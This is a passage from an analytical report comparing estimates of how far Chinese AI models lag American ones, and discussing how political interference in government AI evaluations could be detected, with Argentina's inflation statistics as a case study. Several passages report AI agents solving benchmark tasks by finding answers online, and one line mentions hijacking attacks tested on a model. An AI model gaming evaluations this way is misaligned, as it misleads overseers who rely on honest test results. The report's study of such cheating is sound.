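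The British range is a little generous to V4. V4 matched a model five months older on the short tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. UK AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it didn't tune its set-up for them. A lag of eight months across five domains is easily compatible with a lag of five months or more in hacking.

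Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a lower figure than CAISI using its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. They compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. That probably explains little of the difference from CAISI, because the LessWrong analysis got nearly the same results for the period since mid-2024 when it counted only Chinese open models.

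How an analyst converts a score into a date matters more. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has an index score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). An analyst who matches Kimi to the model just below it would report a lag of eight months, and one who matches it to the first model at or above its score would report five. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used the "at or above" rule with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind.

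The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmark questions are public. The LessWrong analysis used 17 benchmarks and measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The lag was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. CAISI's V4 evaluation included two tests that were at least partly private, and its result of eight months is at the low end of the range for private benchmarks.

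Some estimates are percentages and can't be converted into months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6% for June, based on the language model ranking LiveBench. The gap was 9% in May and averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Near the top of a test, a small percentage gap can mean a long lag. If one model scores 98 and another 95, the gap is about 3% whether the weaker model needs a week or a year to catch up.

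| Source | Comparison | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Five domains, some tests private | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models of equal ability | Overall ability; hacking alone | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, and closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models | Combined index | 4 months |
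| *How far behind are open models* | Best open and closed models | Private tests; public tests | 8 to 10 months; 4 to 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| ChinaTechNews, June 2026 | Chinese and American models | LiveBench score | 6% |

The gap also changes over time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate of three to six months and a later Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It warns that the gap could reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies make it harder for rivals to train on their models' output. It notes that Chinese models slipped slightly on benchmarks recently added to the index of Artificial Analysis, a private company whose ranking also moved when it changed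 the tests.

### The objections and the replies

The German technology site The Decoder came closest to accusing CAISI of bias. Its article *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre "likely has its own political agenda". Its evidence was that CAISI's chart showed American models extending their lead over Chinese ones, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

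Independent measurements don't all agree with Artificial Analysis. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, while UK AISI found that it was shrinking in hacking. A gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier speeds up from 30 to 50 points a month, the gap produced by a steady eight-month lag grows from 240 points to 400. In its text, CAISI claimed only that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months.

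A stronger objection is that outsiders can't inspect the private tests that contributed so much to the result. CAISI defends using them on the grounds that public tests may be contaminated, since V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported than on tests it could not have trained on. The LessWrong results support this, since private tests roughly doubled the lag there as well. The LessWrong analysis suggests that developers of open models train towards public tests or fail to remove the questions from their training data.

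However, private tests may not be equally private for American and Chinese models. CAISI ran V4 on rented servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. To test most closed models, an evaluator has to send the questions to a service run by the developer or its partner. ARC-AGI-2's test set is labeled "semi-private" because of this exposure. According to the LessWrong post, the exposure may have inflated closed models' scores on ARC-AGI-2, which would exaggerate the gap. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on CAISI's questions, but contamination could have helped only the American models.

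CAISI also wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". That is an important safeguard if true, but the evaluation doesn't link to a dated plan, so readers have to take it on trust. The commitment also doesn't cover how the results were presented. One chart shows DeepSeek's results in one panel and CAISI's in another. Judging by the caption, the CAISI panel includes only benchmarks on which V4 lagged, although V4 did better than Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks in the full table. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, one of the three tests that counted most against V4, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of the score with its item response model.

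The reports are also hard to compare with one another. The table in the GLM-5.2 report has no ARC-AGI-2 results and adds a hacking test, ExploitBench. The reported lag fell from eight months for V4 in May to about six for GLM-5.2 in July, but part of that change could come from the different tests rather than from China catching up.

The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 shows how much framing can affect the impression that accurate results give. According to NIST, Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the best models. On average, it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks. Further down, the two offices wrote that Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on its own in one of ten attempts. That is probably the more important finding for a company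 with a poorly defended network, since anyone would soon be able to download the model. But the framing is weak evidence of pressure from Washington, because the British office shared responsibility for the wording. The two offices also called the assessment preliminary and explained that the estimate of Kimi's overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark.

There is also good evidence that CAISI's staff tried to be fair to the Chinese models. They used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that they were running V4 properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests they used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores were 5% to 10% lower. They reported that none of the public hijacking attacks they tried had worked on GLM-5.2, a far better result than DeepSeek's in 2025. CAISI also disclosed an error that had favoured American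 models. NIST reported that CAISI's review of its Cybench records found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online, one for OpenAI's o3, and none for DeepSeek's models.

### How much politics could have moved the result

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is long compared with the other estimates, but not an outlier. Private analysts whom no minister directs reported lags from 3.4 to ten months in the same year, and their methods explain the differences, since they used different tests, models and matching rules. The size of CAISI's estimate is therefore not evidence of interference, and Epoch AI's lower figure alone does not show that the centre is biased.

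The same spread makes political influence harder to rule out. If competent methods can estimate the American lead at either four months or eight, an official who wanted a big lead could favour the method that gives eight, without the staff having to falsify a score. A published method lets outsiders see which choices CAISI made and roughly how they affected the result, but not who preferred them or why.

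A politically motivated official could want either a long or a short lag between American and Chinese models. A long lag supported Lutnick's claim that American AI dominates. Khanna, a critic of the administration, told the Commerce Department that China might be only three to six months behind, and used this to argue that CAISI urgently needed a permanent director. An official who wanted tighter export controls could cite a long lag as proof that controls work or a short one as proof that they are too weak. CAISI's reports contain findings that both sides could use, including that one Chinese model was cheaper than its American rival and another was only about four months behind in hacking.

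The clearest political influence on this series is public. The administration's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the first results in language that CAISI's staff had not used. Readers can correct for the Secretary's language by checking the scores, but they would find it much harder to correct for the omission of any benchmark that CAISI considered but never ran.

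## How political influence is detected and measured

Evidence of political influence comes from records and witnesses, which may show how an office reached its finding, and from comparing that finding with those of other competent evaluators. A table of scores cannot show whether an official had a say in choosing the benchmarks. Records and witnesses can prove that an official gave an order, but often not that the order changed anything. If a comparison shows that the finding is wrong or one-sided, it still does not show who caused this or why.

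### Instructions, drafts, dismissals and testimony

A written instruction proves that an official tried to direct the work, but not that the staff obeyed. The instruction may also have been legitimate, for example if it was an order to hold a report until a company had fixed a flaw.

Successive drafts are often better evidence because they show which words changed and sometimes who changed them. In 2005 The New York Times revealed that Philip Cooney, a White House official and former oil-industry lobbyist, had hand-edited drafts of climate reports that government scientists and their supervisors had already approved. His edits repeatedly made the science sound less certain. A single edit of that kind might correct a mistake, but a series of honest corrections would rarely all change the text in the same direction.

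A dismissal shows that officials had power over the evaluator, but it seldom reveals their motive. For example, there are competing accounts of why Collin Burns was removed from CAISI. Testimony can help explain the motive. A scientist who received an order can describe it and what happened next, though she may have a grudge. If three anonymous officials all heard the same rumour, their accounts count as one source.

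Surveys reach people who would never call a reporter. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a questionnaire to nearly 5,500 scientists at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and 1,586 replied, about 29%. The group's report, *Interference at the EPA* (2008), found that 889 respondents, 60% of those who answered the question, reported personally experiencing at least one kind of political interference in the previous five years. Scientists with a complaint were probably more likely to reply, so 60% is likely too high for the whole agency. But even if none of the scientists who didn't reply had experienced interference, the 889 would be about 16% of everyone who received the questionnaire. Both percentages rely on the scientists' own judgement of what happened to them.

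A survey would work less well at the American testing centre, which has about thirty staff. The same response rate would produce about nine replies, and a manager could probably guess who wrote them.

### Scoring an office's independence

Researchers have also tried to measure how exposed an office is to pressure, whether or not anyone has applied it. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, built an index of formal independence and used it to score 33 regulators in western Europe. The index has 21 questions on five subjects: the agency's head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a term of more than eight years for the agency's head scores 1, a four-year term 0.4, and no fixed term 0. The index averages the answers within each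 subject and then averages the five subjects, which Gilardi weighted equally because he considered any weighting arbitrary. Britain's telecoms regulator scored 0.74 and Belgium's 0.36.

An older index for central banks uses unequal weights. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored 16 features of banking laws in up to 72 countries. Half of the total weight goes to limits on lending to the government, because governments short of money often press their central banks for loans. Only a fifth goes to the governor's appointment, term and dismissal. By the same logic, an index for AI testers could give the most weight to publication.

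Both indexes score the written law, which can differ greatly from what officials do. In Argentina the law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average. Yet Argentina's central bank scored higher for legal independence in the 1980s than Britain's, at 0.40 against 0.27. Across all the countries, Cukierman and colleagues found practically no correlation between a bank's legal score and how often its governor changed.

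Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, looked for the same gap between formal and actual independence among regulators, using the careers of 321 heads of 87 western European agencies. They measured actual independence by combining how long each agency's heads stayed with how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government. This measure had a correlation of only 0.03 with formal independence. Formal independence had a modest effect once they accounted for other differences, such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions able to block the government, but the rule of law had a much larger effect. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, report that formal independence explained about 5% of the variation in actual independence in a sample of 16 regulators.

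Legal and measured independence differ for several reasons. No law can cover every situation, so custom and personal influence settle the rest. In some countries politicians ignore the law, while in Britain and other Commonwealth countries statutes often give ministers broad powers that ministers rarely use. Measures of actual independence, such as how long an agency's head stays in office, are also crude. A head may stay for 15 years because ministers respect her or because she never contradicts them.

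An index of formal independence would provide little information about the American and British testing offices, because both would score close to zero, although only the British one published steadily in 2026. A more useful score would compare each rule with the office's record.

| Decision | Rule to score | Record to score |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Fixed term, with dismissal only for reasons unrelated to findings | Heads who left early or soon after a change of government |
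| Money | Budget set for several years | Cuts that followed unwelcome reports |
| Subject | The office may test any model, including domestic ones | Share of tests the office chose itself |
| Method | Dated test plan before the first result | Benchmarks or reference models changed after the first scores |
| Finding | Nobody outside the office may edit conclusions | Conclusions that changed after outside officials saw a draft |
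| Publication | Deadline for release, with written reasons for any delay | Share of finished assessments published, and how late |

The score should also cover independence from the companies being evaluated. Gilardi and Maggetti measure independence from the regulated industry separately from independence from politicians, partly by counting how often people move between the agency and the industry. A score for an AI office could include how much of its access to models depends on the developers' consent.

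Some of the evidence, such as leadership turnover, is already public. Cukierman and colleagues suggest that a central bank's independence suffers seriously once its governor changes more often than every four or five years. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. That period is too short to give a reliable turnover rate, but the departures do not suggest strength.

The lowest of the six scores matters more than their average, because an official needs only one way to interfere. An office that scored 1 on the first five rows and 0 on the sixth, because a minister blocks every report, would average 0.83 even though the public would never see its work. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) likewise found that undue pressure can come at different points in an agency's life, and that formal protections work only if they shape its daily practice.

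### Five tests of published results

The simplest way to check a government's result is to compare it with a measurement by a group the government does not direct. Suppose a government office reports that a foreign model solves 50% of a set of tasks, and a university reports 56% on the same tasks. One of them may have made an error, or the gap could be due to chance. The office may also grade every model more strictly than the university does, in which case the gap has nothing to do with the model's nationality.

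Measuring the errors on two models helps to separate strictness from favouritism. Let G be the government's score and I the independent score. Let f be the model that officials would like to see do well, and d the one they would like to see do badly. Then

D = (G_f − I_f) − (G_d − I_d)

Suppose the government gives the favoured model 72 and the disfavoured model 50, while an independent laboratory gives them 70 and 56. D is (72 − 70) − (50 − 56), or 8 points, which is the difference between the government's 22-point gap between the models and the laboratory's 14-point gap. If strict marking lowered both models' government scores by five points, D would stay the same.

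If each of the four scores has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of D is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²), or 4 points. The usual 95% range for D runs from about 0 to 16, so this result is only just distinguishable from chance. A critic who compared 20 pairs of models would expect to find about one D this large even if nobody had favoured any model. A standard error of 2 points on a score near 60 requires about 600 questions, and halving it requires about 2,400. Using the same questions for both evaluations reduces the error in D, because an unusually hard or easy selection then affects both and largely cancels out. The critic must decide which model is favoured before seeing the scores, because officials can have reasons to want either a large or a small gap.

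Timing can link an error to a political event. If the government's scores match independent ones for years and diverge just after a minister replaces the staff, the change needs an explanation. The publication of a report near a political event is much weaker evidence, because it can easily happen by chance. Suppose an office publishes four reports a year on random dates, and the year contains 12 major political events. If we count the week before and the week after each event, and none of these periods overlap, they cover 24 of the 52 weeks. The chance that at least one report falls in those weeks is about 92%.

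Another test is to list the designs that a competent evaluator could reasonably have chosen, recompute the result under each, and see where the published result falls. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. CAISI's published scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro allow a small version. There are 84 ways to choose three of the nine benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 has the higher plain average in 71 of them. V4 is ahead in the other 13, none of which includes any of the three benchmarks on which it trailed most.

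Recent research suggests that such reversals are common. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they were meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed much better after the researchers gave every model the same extra training for each test, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in how well developers had prepared their models for particular tests. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined rankings based on people's votes between pairs of answers and found that removing as little as 0.02% of the votes could change which model came first. Evaluation design also affects comparisons between groups of models, as the LessWrong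 analysis of open and closed models showed. An unusual ranking is therefore weak evidence of political influence unless most reasonable designs contradict it.

The last test checks for selective publication. Suppose an office finishes ten assessments, six welcome to the government and four unwelcome, and publishes only the six welcome ones. If it had picked six at random, the chance of picking exactly those would be 1 in 210. The calculation requires a list of every finished assessment, which neither the American nor the British office publishes.

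Selective publication can make a model look better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular ranking site before releasing Llama 4, and that the site let some companies publish only their best results. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 4 points too high. An official who could choose which of many honest test runs to publish could inflate a score in the same way.

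### Argentina's inflation figures

The best demonstration of these tests is Argentina's consumer price index. Inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) reports that the government first tried to find out which shops the statistics office, INDEC, sampled. In January 2007, the government then took direct control of INDEC and fired the people responsible for the index. Official annual inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while inflation expectations in surveys reached 30%.

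Private economists and provincial governments published higher figures. The national government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative, a reasonable objection to a basket of a few products. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) answered this objection with far more data. Every day between October 2007 and March 2011, Cavallo's software recorded the price of everything on sale on supermarket websites, an average of about 20,000 products per retailer. He combined the price changes using INDEC's own weights for each type of product and compared the result with the official figures for food, drink and household goods.

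He first checked the method in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, where the online figures came close to the official ones over the whole period. The close match in Venezuela showed that the method also worked where inflation was high.

| Country | Official inflation per year | Online inflation per year | Official minus online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.19% | 3.00% | +0.19 points |
| Venezuela | 29.38% | 27.43% | +1.95 points |
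| Argentina | 8.38% | 20.14% | −11.76 points |

D is about −12 points (−11.76 − 0.19) with Chile as the comparison and about −14 with Venezuela. D is negative because Argentina's government wanted a low number. Over three and a half years, online prices more than doubled while the official index rose 35%.

Cavallo then tried other designs that might explain the gap. He used a second supermarket that sold only online, mostly to richer customers. He built an index from the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point, in case INDEC was sampling those. He also copied INDEC's published basket of basic foods, whose price rose 91% online but 31% in the official figures. None of these designs produced anything close to the official figures. A difference between online and shop prices also seems unlikely to explain the gap. If only online prices had doubled, internet customers would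 have ended up paying about 50% more than people in the same chain's shops.

The online data start nine months after the takeover, so they cannot show that the gap opened in January 2007. The government's own accounts provide some evidence of the timing. They include a second price index, the GDP deflator, which economists use to remove inflation from economic growth figures. The deflator moved closely with the consumer index from 1994 to 2006, but rose much faster than it from 2007. Cavallo suggests that officials accepted a higher inflation figure in the deflator, where few people would notice it, because using the consumer index would have implied growth of more than 10% for several years.

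The official and online series rose and fell at the same times, which makes simple incompetence unlikely. An index built from one-third of each day's online inflation matched the official one very closely, so Cavallo inferred that someone was probably changing the final totals, which only a handful of people saw, rather than thousands of individual prices. He was unsure of the exact method and of the motive, which may have been to save money on inflation-linked bonds or to hide a rise that officials thought would soon pass.

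Evidence about the government's conduct supported the numerical evidence of manipulation. Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the price index until the takeover, accused President Cristina Kirchner of endorsing the manipulation in a 2009 interview with the newspaper La Nación. In February 2011 several economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Most complied, and seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing theirs. The false price figures also distorted the official poverty rate, which was 9.9%, while Cavallo calculated about 26% using online prices.

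The International Monetary Fund (IMF) acted slowly. Its members must supply it with accurate data, and in July 2011 its board welcomed Argentina's promise to improve its figures (IMF, 2011). On 1 February 2013 the board found that Argentina had not done enough and issued a declaration of censure against the country for breaching its obligations (IMF, 2013). This was the first such censure of a member (Gulf News, *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*), and Argentina now risked losing its voting rights. The board did not have to prove who had changed the figures or why, because the duty was to supply accurate data.

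That December the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had still not adopted the measures the IMF had called for. Its board required a new national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014, and further steps by February 2015, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. Argentina launched the new index in early 2014, but private estimates soon ran well above it. The lasting fix came after the government changed in December 2015. The new government stopped publishing the index, rebuilt it and resumed publication in June 2016, and INDEC warned readers to treat the figures from 2007 to 2015 with caution. The IMF lifted its censure in November 2016. Cavallo's project, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), ended its index for Argentina in February 2018.

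### Why AI evaluations are harder to check

Cavallo had daily prices for three and a half years, while CAISI had published at least five assessments of Chinese models by July 2026. Small distortions are hard to detect in so few reports. Suppose an office shifted every comparison by 2 points in its own side's favour, and each D had a standard error of 4. The average of n independent comparisons has a standard error of 4/√n, so the office would have to publish 16 of them before the average D reached twice its standard error. Argentina's distortion was easy to detect mainly because it was so large.

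Independent evaluators also often can't repeat the measurement. Anyone could look up the price of milk in a Buenos Aires supermarket, but outsiders can't run CAISI's private benchmarks. If they use different tests, D reflects both any political influence and the ordinary disagreement between benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues documented.

A company may update a model without changing its name, so a laboratory that tests it a month after the government may be testing a different version. The weights of an open model stay the same once downloaded, so an independent score is easier to obtain for a disfavoured Chinese model with open weights than for a favoured American model with closed ones. An unreleased model may have no independent score at all.

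Differences in elicitation are probably the most common innocent explanation for a large D. If an office used prompts supplied by the American companies but a generic one for a Chinese model, D would point towards favouritism. D would be the same whether the office did this for political reasons or because the Chinese company didn't reply to a request for prompts. D can also miss real interference, because if an official suppresses a warning about a domestic model, there is no G_f to compare.

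The independent score may be wrong too. Many private evaluators depend on developers for access or money, and an evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with an American company has a reason to score its models generously. Cavallo could test his method in four other countries before he used it on Argentina. The nearest equivalent for AI is another government's tests. UK AISI and CAISI used different tasks and reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which is mild evidence that the US government had not distorted that result. But the two offices cooperate closely, and neither government is neutral about China.

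### When the evidence justifies the word "interference"

An accusation of interference usually needs evidence that a finding changed and evidence of who ordered the change and why. Tests of results can help show the first, but the second has to come from records or witnesses.

| What the evidence shows | What it is fair to call it |
|---|---|
| Results differ from independent ones by more than chance, and nobody knows why | An unexplained discrepancy |
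| Officials gave orders or removed people, with no known effect on a finding | Political control or pressure |
| An order, a matching change in a finding or its publication, and no adequate reason for the change | Interference |

The order should be documented or confirmed by at least two people who received it independently. The best evidence of the change is versions from before and after the order. Officials must also have a chance to explain their reason. If they say they corrected a technical mistake, someone can rerun the test with the correction to see whether the new conclusion holds, and check whether the office made the same correction for other models.

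A very large and persistent discrepancy can make up for some missing documentary evidence. People had good reason to distrust Argentina's price index without seeing a written order, because the government had publicly taken over INDEC and no ordinary choice of shops, products or method produced figures close to INDEC's. No discrepancy in CAISI's published results is nearly as large, so an accusation that officials changed its findings would need much stronger evidence about process. An accusation that officials withheld reports would need less evidence. The June 2026 instruction and a finished assessment kept from the public because of it would be enough, unless officials could give a good reason for withholding that particular report.

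## What independent review can do, and what it needs

Most of the evidence that could prove or disprove interference, such as drafts, test logs and unpublished reports, is inside the testing office. Outsiders can see it only if someone gives them access or the law entitles them to it. In an independent review, people who don't take direction from an evaluation's authors or from officials with a stake in it examine the evaluation. There are at least five forms of independent review, and reviewers can learn different things from each.

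| Kind of review | What it can find | Access it needs | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of methods | A test that can't support its conclusion | The test plan, scoring rules and sample questions | The testing office |
| Replication | Errors in running the test, and lucky results | The same model version, questions and settings | The office, if the questions are private; the developer, if the model is closed |
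| Audit of raw transcripts | Cheating by the model, broken tools, uneven marking | The full record of what the model wrote and did | The office, or a developer with a confidentiality agreement |
| Investigation of conduct | Who gave an order, and why | Emails, drafts and testimony | Officials who claim privilege or delay |
| Parallel testing by another government | Errors or bias peculiar to one office | The model, and staff able to test it | The developer, if the model is closed; either government |

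### What each review has found in practice

Peer review is the easiest form of independent review because reviewers often need only the written method. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts read the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. A review like this can expose a weak test, but it can't show that somebody deleted unwelcome results from a good one. CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift, now open for public comment, invites peer review of its general methods but not of any particular assessment.

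Replication can show that a score isn't reproducible, but it seldom shows why. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the set, tested the version OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%. The released version differed from the earlier one, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, so the gap did not prove that anyone had misreported a score.

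An audit of transcripts can catch errors that a replication would repeat. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), used a language model to search the logs of AI agents on several benchmarks and found that some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Anyone who reran the test under the same conditions might have got the same inflated score. CAISI found similar cheating when it reviewed its own Cybench records. An outside auditor could also re-mark a sample of answers with the models' names hidden, which would show whether staff had been stricter with Chinese models.

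Only an investigation of conduct is designed to establish who gave an order. In September 2019 President Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, and the National Weather Service's office in Birmingham told the public it would not. Five days later the service's parent agency, part of the Commerce Department, disowned the forecasters' statement in an unsigned release. The department's Inspector General interviewed the people involved and read their messages. She concluded in 2020 that the department had led a flawed process that gave the weather service too little say, which checking the forecast again could not have revealed. She also complained that the department was holding up her report with vague claims of privilege.

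The same Inspector General's office covers CAISSI but has no authority over White House staff. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president has less control over it. In 2022 it examined four federal health agencies and found that none had procedures for reporting political interference. The agencies had identified no formal complaints since 2010, but employees told GAO about incidents they had seen and not reported, sometimes because they feared retaliation. The absence of complaints at an AI testing office is therefore weak evidence that nobody has interfered.

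Congressional committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents. The Los Angeles Times' *These California lawmakers are positioned to reshape Washington's climate agenda* (2026) names Democrat Zoe Lofgren as the likely chair of the House Science Committee once her party takes control in January 2027. But committee investigations can also be a form of political pressure. Under Republican leadership, the same committee opened an inquiry into the National Academies of Sciences over a report that reaffirmed the evidence for climate change.

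Parallel testing is most useful when each government knows something that the other doesn't. In 2025, several members of the international network of testing institutes jointly tested two models in ten languages. They compared a language model's marks with those of human reviewers, which a single institute would struggle to do in so many languages. Transformer reports that the American and British offices also have a memorandum on sharing research and model testing. Their joint report on Kimi K3 came out of this relationship. However, the offices settle their disagreements before publishing a joint report, so the public can't see where they differed, as it could with two separate reports.

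### When a second opinion adds little

Two evaluators who agree are much better evidence than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each measures a model's ability with an error of variance σ², and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4 = σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

If the two evaluators' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging their results halves the variance. If ρ is 0.8, averaging reduces the variance by only a tenth, to 0.9σ². If each evaluator has a standard error of 4 points, averaging reduces it to 2.8 points in the first case and 3.8 in the second.

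Adding more evaluators of the same kind barely improves the precision of their average, because they tend to make the same errors. If each evaluator's error has variance σ² and any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n evaluators has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n, which never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.8, the average of a hundred evaluators is less precise than the average of two independent ones.

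Evaluators with correlated errors also agree more often, which makes them look more reliable than they are. If each result has a standard error of σ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between two results is 2σ²(1 − ρ). With the same standard error of 4 points, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 points when the errors are independent and 2.5 points when their correlation is 0.8.

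The figure of 0.8 is invented, but some correlation is very likely. Two offices may use the same public benchmark, with the same errors in its answer key. They may take their prompts from the same developer, or get the same few days of access. Using different language models as markers only partly solves this. Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A bias that all the evaluators share is worse, because averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

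A second government with enough time should rerun part of the first office's test, because reusing the same questions is still the best way to check whether that office favoured one model. It should also run a test of its own, because different questions are better for finding out how capable the model is.

### Who pays the outside evaluators

Private evaluators could provide some of this variety, but there are only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, according to an estimate that NPR quotes. They have no standard arrangement with developers, who have most of the bargaining power. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

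A contract can even forbid testing. Ho and colleagues describe a start-up that offered its AI platform to a law school on terms that banned any "test or review". The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Federal agencies have more protection because budget-office rules require them to keep the ability to test the AI tools they buy for high-stakes uses.

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees apart from free use of their products. It admits that this access gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. In the same disclosure, which NPR examined, METR reported that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Some people on the project also had close personal relationships with company employees.

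The consulting firm Accenture has a more conventional conflict of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture's evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to its employees'. Another part of Accenture has a deal to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. METR has disclosed more ties than Accenture, but that could mean only that METR is more candid.

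Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that covers conflicts of interest and working conditions. Disclosure helps readers, but it doesn't give an evaluator more time or another source of access. The EU has gone a little further. Under its code of practice, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" must give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

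### The White House accord's auditors

Under the September 2026 accord, companies promised to hire external auditors, who report to a committee of each company's board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors or set a common test method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or accept a scope too narrow to include the main danger. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain from stricter qualifications for auditors. Her objection is still good, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

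These audits also can't replace a government evaluation. An auditor may confirm that a company's alarms work without measuring how well its model can hack. Auditors examine the companies, so they have no reason to look at CAISSI's drafts or emails and would not find an official's order to change a report. Auditors could still help indirectly by publishing test results that outsiders could compare with CAISSI's.

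Legal liability may also affect what auditors are willing to report. *Independent Evaluations*, part of an earlier report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), mentions a proposal to keep AI audits close to yes-or-no questions because auditors might be liable for false assurance. Such verdicts would be easier to check, but a plain "yes" would give readers less information than a score with its margin of error.

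### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The day before Trump announced the accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published a more demanding scheme. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, so developers would no longer choose who evaluates them. Companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the system.

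Good evidence from outside AI supports this kind of design. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo and colleagues, studied pollution audits of 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other people recheck some readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

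The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment can't be separated from the rest. Rechecking mattered too, and taking a second reading at a chimney is easier than repeating a test on a model that the developer has since updated. An AI clearinghouse would need a right to saved model versions and transcripts, or nobody could recheck the auditors' work.

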